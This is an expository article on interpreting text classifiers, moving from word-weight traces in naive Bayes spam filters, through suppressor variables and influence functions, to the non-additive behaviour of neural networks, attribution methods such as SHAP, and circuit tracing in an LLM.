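| WANT | +4.60 | ? | −2.96 |
| TO | +4.48 | -- | −2.23 |
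| KNOW | +3.47 | HEY | −1.39 |
| THIS | +3.01 | DUDEZ | −1.39 |
| ANYONE | +2.03 | AUTOCODING | −1.39 |
| CAN | +2.03 | THING. | −1.39 |
| GET | +1.71 | WAREZ | −1.39 |
| GET | +1.71 | | |

The total is 10.93, which corresponds to a spam probability of .99998. "To" and "this" aren't signs of spam, but their capitalised forms were much more common in spam than in good mail in the training messages. Naive Bayes treats the eight tokens on the left as independent evidence, although they all result from the writer's decision to use capitals. Typing the message in lower case would have replaced all eight at once. Deleting words one at a time doesn't test the effect of that change, so it can't identify the capitals as the cause.

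Graham had warned Peters in August 2002 that distinguishing capitals and punctuation would cause too many errors unless the training collection was large. Peters kept the distinction. He had read every false positive from 80,000 test messages and thought ignoring capitals or punctuation would have prevented only this one. "FREE" in capitals was also one of his most useful signs of spam. Five months later, Graham's filter also distinguished capitals.

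The SpamBayes developers found that HTML tokens such as "font" and "table" tended to occur together, so the filter penalised legitimate messages several times for using HTML. They got the best results by removing most of the HTML.

### Tokens that repeat

Peters' early filter also counted each repetition of a token as new evidence. It produced false positives on about 8 in every 4,000 legitimate messages, and Peters considered the repeated counting an obvious factor in several of them.

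One misclassified message was a conference announcement with rows of asterisks. Three identical rows took up three of the 15 places, and each added 4.60 to the message's total, which was only 4.09. If the filter had counted the row once, the total would have been −5.10, unless other tokens that indicate spam had filled the two free places.

Graham advised Peters to count each word only once. This fixed the false positives that Peters had mentioned, but in 20 test runs there was no clear effect on false positives and weak evidence of more false negatives.

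Another of his examples suggests why. A beginner had sent an HTML message asking about Python, and the filter counted one HTML tag three times towards spam, but it also counted "Python", "Prolog" and "Thanks," twice each against spam. Counting each token once would have raised the total from 10.1 to 16.4, again ignoring any tokens that would have filled the freed places.

### Pairs of words as tokens

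Treating pairs of neighbouring words as additional tokens partly remedies the loss of word order. If "good" has a weight of +2, "not" has a weight of 0 and the pair "not good" has a weight of −4, the phrase scores −2. The score is still an exact sum, and the table now has a row for the combination.

Programs can also mark where a word occurs. In Graham's newer filter, "free" had a spam probability of 98% in the subject line and 65% in the body of a message.

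Pairs capture only a little of the word order, however. Andreas lists "bad", "not bad", "not so bad" and "wouldn't have been so bad but". Of the three longer phrases, a pair covers only "not bad". Once "so" comes between "not" and "bad", the token "not bad" no longer matches.

Longer sequences are rarer, so the program has less evidence about each one. As *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) points out, a classifier that counts sequences can't apply what it has learned about "I love" to "we love". Graham's marks and capitals increased the number of tokens his filter recognised from about 23,000 to 187,000, which he compared to having a smaller collection of mail. The filter might have a spam probability close to 1 for "free" with two exclamation marks but no probability for "free" with seven. In that case it used the probability of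 a less specific version of the token, so anyone tracing a mistake would have to check which version it used.

Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, added word pairs to SpamBayes. With 963 training messages, this increased the size of the database from 2,544 to 10,288 kilobytes. It also raised the score of a long, chatty spam message from the low 80s out of 100 to 95.34, just above his cutoff of 95. One of the pairs responsible was "any questions,", which had a spam probability of .91 because it had occurred in two spam messages and no good ones. Another was "than years", which came from "more than 30 years ago" because the program skipped words of fewer than three characters.

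Counting a pair of words as well as each word in it uses the same evidence more than once. Peters (2003) says in *testing tweaks* that this leads to mistakes that make no sense to a human reader. He preferred to divide each message into single words and pairs that don't overlap, keeping a pair only when it was stronger evidence than either of its words.

Adding information about word order doesn't necessarily make a classifier more accurate. When Pang and colleagues added word pairs, the number of features doubled to 32,330, but their support vector machine's accuracy went from 82.9% to 82.7%. When they marked each word's position instead, accuracy was 81.6%. Tagging negated words made hardly any difference. A full-length review probably contains enough other evidence that one misread negation seldom decides the label.

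### A comparison on slang

Neural networks take the surrounding words into account, but they still make mistakes about context. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *The BD-LSC Dataset*, tested several models on ten words with both standard and slang senses, such as "salty", "germ" and "rodent". Each model had to choose the sense of the word in passages from 1980 to 2020. The researchers then examined 100 mistakes by each of three models. One was an n-gram model, which counts short sequences of words or characters. The others were BERT-large, a neural network that they trained further for the task, and GPT-4o, an LLM that received a few examples in its instructions:

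| Type of mistake | N-gram model | BERT-large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 24 | 20 | 18 |
| Names | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Clues far from the word | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Idioms and common phrases | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Metaphor and sarcasm | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| No clear cause | 30 | 36 | 37 |

The n-gram model classified "Brownie" as food in a sentence where Brownie crept along a hallway and bolted through the front door, while BERT-large and GPT-4o classified it as a name. But in a sentence about villagers setting traps for a "rodent" that kept stealing their food, the n-gram model correctly chose the animal, while the other two chose the insult. The n-gram model also correctly classified "germ" as an insult for an unwelcome party guest, whereas GPT-4o chose the microorganism.

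The table shows how each model's mistakes are distributed across categories, not how often they occur. Averaged over the three periods in the data, the n-gram model was wrong in about 33% of cases, BERT-large in 25% and GPT-4o in 20%. If the samples are representative, the models made roughly 8, 5 and 4 context mistakes per 100 passages, respectively. All three made between 2 and 3 idiom mistakes per 100 passages, so the n-gram model's apparent advantage on idioms mostly disappears.

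Aloraini and Batista-Navarro's "n-gram model" was also whichever of several algorithms did best for each word and period, rather than a single word-list classifier. Many of these algorithms were not additive, so their decisions have no exact table of contributions. BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-4o from May 2024, so the error rates of these neural networks are a poor guide to those of late-2026 models.

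## Why a word has the weight it has

One web page lost its adult label when Martens and Provost's program removed the words "searches" and "airline". This explains the label, but not why the classifier counted "airline" towards adult content. Tracing the score can't explain that, because a trace only shows how existing weights add up in one message. Finding out where the weights came from requires going back to the person who wrote the word list or to the messages the classifier learned from.

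In a hand-written list, a word's weight comes from the reasoning of whoever wrote the list. Only the people who wrote Claude Code's frustration list know why it includes "damn it" but not "dammit". How easily a learned weight can be explained depends on the training method.

### Counting in naive Bayes

Since naive Bayes computes each weight separately, explaining one only requires finding the training messages that contain the word and looking at their labels.

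Suppose the dentist's filter is a naive Bayes classifier, and its spam and good training messages contain the same total number of words. "Click" occurs 82 times in the spam and 24 times in the good mail. Adding one to each count gives "click" a weight of ln(83/25), or 1.2, as in the dentist's message.

Anyone who has the training mail can read the messages behind those 106 occurrences. Perhaps 50 of the 82 in spam come from identical copies of one advertisement. With a single copy in the training data, the spam count would be 33 and the weight would be ln(34/25), or 0.31. If the advertisement contains none of the dentist's other words, the rest of the score would hardly change. The total would fall from 0.8 to about −0.1, and the patient would get the message. In that case, the filter made its mistake because it was trained on 50 copies of the advertisement, which a table of contributions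 would not show.

### Words that occur together

In logistic regression and support vector machines, a word's own counts don't determine its weight. Suppose "account" and "number" always occur together in the training messages, once each. Training can establish that the pair should add 2.0 to the score, but not how to divide the 2.0 between the two words. With a base term of −1.5 and a threshold of 0, these are some of the possibilities:

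| Weight of "account" | Weight of "number" | Score with both words | Score with only "account" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 (spam) | 0.5 (spam) |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 (spam) | −0.5 (good) |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 (spam) | −1.5 (good) |
| 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 (spam) | 1.5 (spam) |

All four classifiers give every training message the same score, so they fit the training data equally well. But they give different scores to a new message that contains only "account". In the last row, "number" looks like a sign of good mail, although it occurred in exactly the same messages as "account".

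Most programs choose among the rows by penalising large weights. A common penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 4, 2, 4 and 10 for the four rows. The equal split has the smallest sum, so each word gets 1.0. Another common penalty uses the sum of the weights ignoring their signs, which is 2, 2, 2 and 4. It rules out the last row but does not favour any of the first three, so the result depends on details of the training program.

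Without a penalty, a word's final weight can depend on its starting weight. If two words have identical counts, each training step changes their weights by the same amount. For example, if "account" starts at 0.5 and "number" at −0.3, and training adds 0.9 to each, they end at 1.4 and 0.6. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, describe a similar effect for models with a quadratic loss, where step-by-step training ends at the best-fitting weights closest to the starting point.

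The weight of "account" also depends on what else the program counts. If the program treats the pair "account number" as a third token, the squared penalty splits the total weight of 2.0 three ways, and "account" drops from 1.0 to about 0.67 even though the mail is the same. So a word with a low weight may be weak evidence, or the weight may be split between it and other tokens.

In real mail, few pairs of words always occur together. If 200 training messages contain both words and three contain only "account", those three messages largely determine how the weight is split between the words. Changing the labels of those three messages could change both weights a lot while leaving their sum nearly the same. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a brain-imaging study, makes the general point that correlated predictors make a model's weights less stable without harming its performance.

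None of this affects the trace. If "account" has a weight of 1.0, it added 1.0 to the score, but the weight doesn't measure how suspicious the word is.

### Words that cancel noise

A word can earn a large weight even if it is equally common in spam and good mail. Imagine that a company's mail system adds a footer to half of all messages, whether or not they are spam. The footer contains "invoice" and "confidential" once each. Spammers also write "invoice" once in their own text, and nobody else does. There are then four kinds of message, which we can assume are equally common:

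| Message | Count of "invoice" | Count of "confidential" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, no footer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good, with footer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| spam, no footer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| spam, with footer | 2 | 1 | 1 |

"Confidential" occurs in half of the spam and half of the good mail, so it is useless as evidence on its own. A classifier that counts only "invoice" can get at most 75% of the messages right, because spam without a footer and good mail with one both have a count of 1. But a classifier with a weight of +1 for "invoice", −1 for "confidential" and a threshold of 0.5 gets every message right, because the negative weight cancels the "invoice" in the footer.

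Statisticians call a feature like "confidential" a suppressor variable. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned about such features because many brain researchers took a large weight as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1, although the second records no brain signal.

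In another of their examples, the first measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived a formula for cases like this:

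$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Here $w_2$ is the suppressor's weight, $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of that noise. In the example, $c$ is about −0.77 and $s_1$ is about 2.6 times $s_2$, which gives a ratio of 2. The ratio has no upper limit, because a suppressor that varies only slightly needs a very large weight to cancel the noise in the other feature.

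Suppose a spammer writes "confidential invoice" in a message without a footer. The score is 1 − 1 = 0, so the message reaches the inbox. The trace correctly attributes the mistake to "confidential", since the filter would have caught the message without that word. But this doesn't show that the word is more common in good mail.

To find which features are associated with the label, Haufe and colleagues calculate the covariance between each feature and the classifier's score across the data set. In the footer example, this gives 0.25 for "invoice" and 0 for "confidential". They conclude that the weights themselves show these associations only if the features are uncorrelated, which words in a message seldom are.

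### Do explanation methods notice?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested this on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal that determined the label was in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the label affected the upper left and upper right corners, so a classifier could use the upper right to cancel the noise in the upper left.

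The researchers trained logistic regression on 100 such data sets at each of several signal strengths. Most explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, marked the upper right corner as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means perfectly separating informative from uninformative pixels, LIME levelled off at about 0.6, while the covariance method came close to 1 when the signal was strong.

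Testing an explanation by deleting features doesn't expose the problem. The 2023 paper by Wilming and colleagues shows that removing a suppressor makes the classifier worse, so it appears important in a deletion test. In the footer example, dropping "confidential" from the list would lower accuracy from 100% to 75%.

Whether the methods are wrong depends on what the explanation is for. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that for most of its usual purposes, an explanation should give importance only to features statistically associated with the label. They add that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its data arose. Their standard is reasonable for someone who wants to learn what spam looks like. But an explanation of why the "confidential invoice" message got through would be unfaithful if it gave "confidential"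 no importance, because the word lowered the score by 1.

Several researchers have tried to reduce the credit that suppressors receive. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the covariance idea to nonlinear classifiers and got better results than other methods on artificial images. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, removed the correlations between pixels before training. This often helped, but the improvement varied considerably across the 16 explanation methods they tried. Since these tests used images, they don't show how often a suppressor gets a large weight in a mail filter.

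### From a mistake back to the training messages

Even when weights depend on each other, one can measure a training message's effect directly by removing it, retraining the classifier and comparing the results. Doing this for every message in a collection of 4,000 means retraining the classifier 4,000 times.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining with a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. An influence function estimates how much removing a training message $z$ would change the classifier's loss on another message $t$. The loss, $L$, measures how badly the classifier fits a message. With $n$ training messages, the estimate is

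$$\Delta L(t) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The last factor, $\nabla L(z)$, is how strongly $z$ pushes on each weight during training. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the training data resist a change in the weights. Dividing the push by the resistance gives the change in the weights, and $\nabla L(t)$ converts that into a change in the loss on the message in question, $t$. The resistance is low when few messages affect a weight, so the three messages with "account" but not "number" would have a large influence on a new message that contains only "account".

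Suppose a classifier has a single word and no base term, and the word occurs once in each of 10 spam messages and 5 good ones. Logistic regression gives the word a weight of ln(10/5), or 0.693, so a message containing it has a spam probability of 2/3. Each spam message pushes the weight up with a strength of 1/3, which is 1 minus that probability, and each good message pushes it down with a strength of 2/3. The total resistance is 15 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 3.33.

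| Message removed | Estimated change in weight | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| one of the 10 spam messages | −0.100 | −0.105 |
| one of the 5 good messages | +0.200 | +0.223 |

The estimates are close, and they show that messages the classifier fits badly have more influence than typical ones.

The method is well justified for logistic regression with a squared penalty because the training loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Training without a given message would therefore lead to exactly one set of weights, which in a large collection is usually close to the existing set. Without the penalty, words that always occur together would make the loss flat in some directions, so $H$ would have no inverse and the formula could not be used.

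Koh and Liang tested the estimates on images of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retraining a logistic regression each time, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. For a linear support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner, the estimates were much too large. After Koh and Liang smoothed the corner, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes.

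They also showed that influence can reveal a cause that is not visible in the weights. They used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the other 21, so that 3 of the 4 remaining children had returned. The resulting classifier mislabelled many children in the test data.

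The weights did little to explain the mistakes, since 14 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influences for one child the classifier had got wrong, each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital made this mistake more likely, and the fourth made it less likely.

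### Influence in neural networks

The results for neural networks are less clear. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a small image network, but they measured the actual changes by continuing to train the existing network instead of retraining it from scratch. Bae and colleagues note that a 2020 study by Basu and colleagues called the estimates for neural networks "fragile" because they often failed to predict the effect of retraining.

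Bae and colleagues confirmed that the estimates work well for logistic regression with a squared penalty. But for five neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. One reason is that a network's training can end at many sets of weights that fit equally well, so the result depends on the starting point, as it does for "account" and "number" without a penalty. Another is that developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

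Bae and colleagues found that the estimates approximate how the trained network would change if it had to fit one training example worse while its weights and other predictions stayed as close as possible to their current values. The estimates' correlations with that change ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Bae and colleagues consider the estimates good enough to find mislabelled training examples, but they don't establish that the network would have avoided a mistake if its developers had left an example out.

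*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets a training example's positive influence score to mean that the model would be less confident in its prediction without that example. This is a good approximation for logistic regression with a squared penalty, but for a neural network, the 2022 results suggest treating the score as a guide to which examples to read.

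Another approach builds the link to the training data into the network. In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) designed a network whose prediction is an explicit weighted sum over training examples, though it remains hard to explain why each example gets its weight.

### What a surprising weight can indicate

If a weight looks strange, reading the messages it was computed from may show that it reflects a real pattern. "Perl" was strong evidence against spam in Graham's mail because he wrote about programming. The pattern may hold only for one person's mail, and it may be indirect, as with "confidential" and the footer.

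A word can also get a strange weight by chance. Suppose spam and good mail are equally common, and a word unrelated to either occurs in two training messages. The chance that both messages are spam is one in four. Among 10,000 such words, about 2,500 would occur only in spam and would look like evidence of it. This may be how the word pair "any questions," came to count as evidence of spam in Peters' filter. Counting the word in a fresh set of labelled messages is a good test, because a chance pattern is unlikely to recur.

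The third possibility is that people mislabelled some of the training messages. One wrong label can greatly change the weight of a rare word. If a word occurs in ten spam messages and no good ones, and the two collections are the same size, naive Bayes gives it a weight of ln(11/1), or 2.40. If someone marks one of the ten as good, the weight falls to ln(10/2), or 1.61. The difference is about as large as the dentist's entire score. Martens and Provost found pages with apparently wrong labels in their test data, and similar mistakes in the training data would have lowered the weights of words such as "porn".

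Koh and Liang tried using influence to find wrong labels in 4,147 training emails. They reversed the labels of a random 10% and trained a logistic regression on word counts. Then they ranked the emails by how much worse the classifier would fit each one without training on it. Checking the emails in this order fixed the labels faster than checking them at random or starting with those the classifier fitted worst. An unusual email with the right label can also rank high, so someone still has to read each email before changing its label.

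## Why a neural network does not give the same exact answer

In an additive model, a word's learned weight adds the same amount to the score of every message that contains the word once, so the table for the dentist's message accounts for the whole score. Anyone with a large neural network's file can read all its weights, often billions of them, but none of them is the amount that "free" adds to the score.

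The argument that a network cannot give the same kind of answer has two premises:

1. A list with one number for each word can be exact and unique only if the score is a sum of separate amounts, one for each word.
2. In a neural network, a word's effect on the score depends on which other words are present.

If both are true, a neural network has no such list in general.

The numbers assigned to a message's words are exact if they add up to the right score for the message and for every shortened version of it. The dentist's table meets this standard. For example, it gives the correct score of −2.0 when "free" and "click" are removed. Matching the full message's score is not enough, because countless sets of numbers have the right total. By this standard, the first premise is close to a definition, because if each word always adds the same amount, the score is a sum of fixed amounts. The second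 premise is a claim about how networks behave, so it needs evidence.

### Two words are enough

Suppose a network scores film reviews, with positive scores for favourable ones, and gives these results:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (no words) | 0 |
| good | +2 |
| not | 0 |
| not good | −2 |

The first three rows require a base term of 0, a weight of +2 for "good" and a weight of 0 for "not". The sum for "not good" is then +2, but the network's score is −2. No other weights can match all four scores, because in any additive model the scores of "good" and "not" have the same total as the scores of "not good" and the empty text. The network's totals are +2 and −2, which differ by 4, so the errors of any additive model on these four texts add up to at least 4.

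One can still ask how much each word contributed to the −2, but the answer depends on how one asks:

| Method | "good" | "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each word alone | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Delete each word from "not good" | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Add "not" first, then "good" | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Add "good" first, then "not" | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| Average the two orders (Shapley values) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

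For an additive model, all five rows would be the same. Here they disagree, although the arithmetic in each is correct.

Shapley values average each word's contribution over both orders, which is a reasonable compromise because there is no reason to prefer one order. "Not" adds 0 if it comes first and −4 if it comes second, which averages to −2. "Good" adds +2 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, which averages to 0. Yet deleting "good" would raise the score from −2 to 0, so a Shapley value of 0 doesn't mean that the word made no difference. One could also reasonably say that "good" kept its usual +2 and "not" caused the whole reversal.

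Adding a separate row for the pair, like the earlier token "not good" with its weight of −4, leaves only one set of values that reproduces all four scores. The same method works for any classifier if one runs the classifier on every possible selection of a message's words and gives each combination its own row. However, a message with ten different words can need 1,023 rows, and one with twenty can need 1,048,575. An exact and unique account therefore exists for a neural network, but its rows are combinations of words, and it is far too long to read.

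### How a network makes words depend on each other

Most LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The program first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention step compares the vectors and calculates weights for how much information each token takes from the others. These weights are never negative and sum to 1, so each token receives a weighted average. The network adds this average to the token's own vector and puts the result through a nonlinear function. The next layer repeats the process with the new vectors. After the last layer, the program computes the score from the vector of a single token.

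By the second layer, the vector for "good" can therefore contain information about "not". The nonlinear function can then treat the combination differently from either word. A single unit is enough to produce the four scores above. If $g$ and $n$ are 1 when "good" and "not" are present and 0 when they are absent, then

$$\text{score} = 2g - 4\max(0,\ g + n - 1)$$

The second term is zero unless both words are present.

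Leemann and colleagues proved that the averaging in the attention step prevents transformers from representing additive models. They compared texts that differ only in how many times they contain one word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". The average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the network gives both texts the same score. An additive model would add the word's weight each time the word appears. The only exceptions are trivial models, whose score never changes or depends only on the first token.

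The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers add to each vector, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They generated artificial texts from a ten-word vocabulary and chose the labels so that the true log-odds was a sum of word weights. After training on these texts, BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT and the early LLM GPT-2 gave almost the same score however often "perfect" occurred. Adding layers did not help. But simple networks without attention learned the sum fairly well, and logistic regression is itself a neural network with a single layer, so the second premise isn't true of every neural network.

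The proof also doesn't rule out a transformer that adds a fixed amount for each distinct word, because a word list that counts each word only once gives "perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect" the same score too.

A better reason to accept the second premise is that these networks can handle negation. As "not good" and "not bad" showed earlier, fixed word weights can't do that in every case. This ability makes the network better than a word list, but it also rules out an exact list of contributions.

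Attention also makes unrelated words affect each other, since each new word takes a share of the average. The mail filter with tf-idf values had a similar problem, where neutral words diluted the rest. To describe this dilution, Leemann and colleagues give each word two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

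A word's value is the score it would have by itself, and its importance determines how much it counts beside other words. Suppose "great" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0. Their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the score of "the great" is 2.76.

When the researchers deleted up to ten random tokens from a text, this model predicted the network's new score with up to 70% less error than the next best method. Even with two numbers per word, it can't represent the "not good" example, because no weighted average of 0 and +2 equals −2.

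### Substitutes for an exact contribution

The most direct substitute is to fit an additive model anyway and accept some error. LIME does this with the scores of shortened copies of a text. If all four texts in the example count equally, the best fit has a base term of 1, a weight of 0 for "good" and a weight of −2 for "not". It predicts scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1 instead of 0, 2, 0 and −2, an error of 1 each time. But LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text, which reduces the error there and increases it for the others. One can measure the error by comparing the predictions with the network's real scores.

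Shapley values add up to the network's score, apart from a constant for the empty text. But they no longer predict how the score changes if someone deletes a word, and they take a lot of computation. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Than Words* that an exact calculation for $T$ tokens needs the scores of $2^T$ versions of the text. For 30 tokens, that is more than a billion. Programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a much smaller sample, so two runs on the same text can give different answers.

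Integrated gradients also divide the whole score. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one changes an input slightly. The method begins with a baseline, such as a text made up of "unknown" tokens, and gradually changes its vectors into those of the real text. At each small step, it multiplies the rate of change by the size of the step and credits the result to the token. No actual text corresponds to the points along the way, but the network's behaviour there affects the result. Consider a second small network:

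$$\text{score} = 2g - 4\max(0,\ g + 2n - 2)$$

It gives the same scores as the first network for all four texts. Now let $g$ and $n$ rise together from 0 to 1. The first network's negative term is active for the second half of the path, while the second network's is active only for the last third, where it is steeper:

| | "good" | "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | −2 | −2 |
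| Second network | +0.67 | −2.67 | −2 |

The two networks treat every real text identically, yet they get different explanations.

Attention weights are readily available because the network computes them itself, but they are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against the label. They also give only the share that one token takes from another token's vector, and a large share of a vector close to zero has almost no effect. Leemann and colleagues cite Kobayashi and others, who argued for this reason that attention weights alone are insufficient. After the first layer, the vector for "good" may also contain information from the rest of the sentence, so attention to that vector isn't necessarily attention to "good" alone.

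### Do the substitutes agree?

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested how stable such explanations are. They added new layers to four existing networks from the BERT family and trained each one twice on four sets of texts. The two versions differed only in the random starting values of the new layers, and they agreed on the vast majority of labels. The researchers then compared the quarter of the tokens that each explanation ranked highest. They repeated the comparison with an "untrained" version whose new layers still had random values:

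| Method | Overlap between two trained versions | Overlap between trained and untrained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The overlap is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 65% means that the two lists share about 79% of their tokens, while two random lists would have an overlap of about 14%. The explanations are therefore far from random, but the second version could easily give a different explanation to someone who reads only the top few words.

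The results in the untrained column are a bigger problem for the gradient methods. Their rankings for a trained network were about as similar to their rankings for a network never trained on the task as to their rankings for another trained network. Part of that similarity may be legitimate, since the "untrained" network kept the layers already trained on general language. SHAP did clearly better on this test.

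Differences between two trained versions are less damaging. As the example of "account" and "number" showed, two linear classifiers can agree on every training message while dividing the weight differently, yet each one's table is exact. Two networks might likewise reach the same labels in different ways. The difficulty is that a network has no exact table to check the explanation against.

The methods also disagree with each other. On film reviews, the researchers deleted tokens in the order each method recommended until BERT's label changed. On average, they had to delete 10% of the tokens with SHAP's order, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with plain gradients, and 58% with a random order.

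Leemann and colleagues ran a related deletion test, in which lower scores are better. Averaged over three networks, SHAP scored 0.032, LIME 0.094 and integrated gradients 0.502. LIME's average was poor mostly because of GPT-2. On BERT, LIME scored 0.024, SHAP 0.026 and the researchers' own method between 0.023 and 0.031, depending on the version. So an additive explanation can find the influential words well even though it can't reproduce the network's scores.

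Ranking whole sentences instead of tokens makes explanations more consistent, though it locates the cause of a mistake less precisely. *More Than Words* reports that sentence rankings varied less than token rankings, both between trained versions and between runs of SHAP. People who had to label the texts themselves were also more accurate when the program highlighted sentences. These results make sense if many interactions between words take place within a sentence, since "not" and "good" then stay together.

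*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares explaining neural networks to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the large number of tests. The paper argues that explanations need similar statistical checks, because many explanation methods produce plausible results even for networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, with a margin of error and explicit alternatives to test it against.

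### What a Shapley value leaves open

Even exact Shapley values can fail to show how deleting a word would change the score, which someone investigating a wrong label is likely to ask. In the example, "good" has a value of 0 and "not" has a value of −2. An additive classifier with weights of 0 and −2 would have the same Shapley values for "not good". But deleting "good" would raise the score by 2 in the example and leave the additive classifier's score unchanged.

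*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version of this. The theorem covers every method that is both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a baseline, and linear if it treats each feature separately when the features don't interact. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but LIME does not.

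Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, and someone wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. A positive attribution for income doesn't establish that it would, because the attribution compares the applicant with a baseline that may be far away. The applicant's score could be higher than the baseline's and still fall as income rises from its current level. Researchers have shown that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. A rule based only on the attribution therefore can't guarantee a better result than guessing.

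This describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. The researchers checked by training ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

The theorem does not apply directly to word deletion because it assumes features that can take many values, such as income or the brightness of a pixel, whereas a word is either in a message or not. None of the eight data sets contained text. For words, the simple example with "good" is more relevant than the theorem.

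Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. In one of their examples with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases where a small change matters, without any false alarms. Testing single words takes far fewer runs, since deleting each word in turn from a 100-word message takes only 100.

### Tracing the network's own steps

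The methods so far mostly treat the network as a device that turns a text into a score. Anthropic's researchers have tried to follow the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, which recovers an exact sum by changing the quantities being added.

The researchers first train artificial units called features to imitate the network's nonlinear layers. Many features respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they then fix the attention weights at the values the network computed and add error terms to correct the features' mistakes. The input to each feature is now a sum in which every earlier feature adds its activity times a weight. This is the same formula as for a word's contribution in a mail filter, but the weights apply to that prompt only, and most of the rows are features instead of words.

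*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". A table with one row for each word of the prompt would have no row for Texas, although it was an important step toward the answer.

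Because the attention weights are fixed, the trace shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the network moved it. In another example, a model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt had already given the N. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the trace. The researchers suspect that it mainly affected where the network directed its attention, which the method can't explain. If they are right, a word could matter a great deal even if its measured contribution is close to zero.

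The traces are also large and incomplete. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the units and about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections. Without the error terms, the imitation of a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half of the cases in a test set that excluded the easiest ones. The traces gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they warn that their published examples are the successes.

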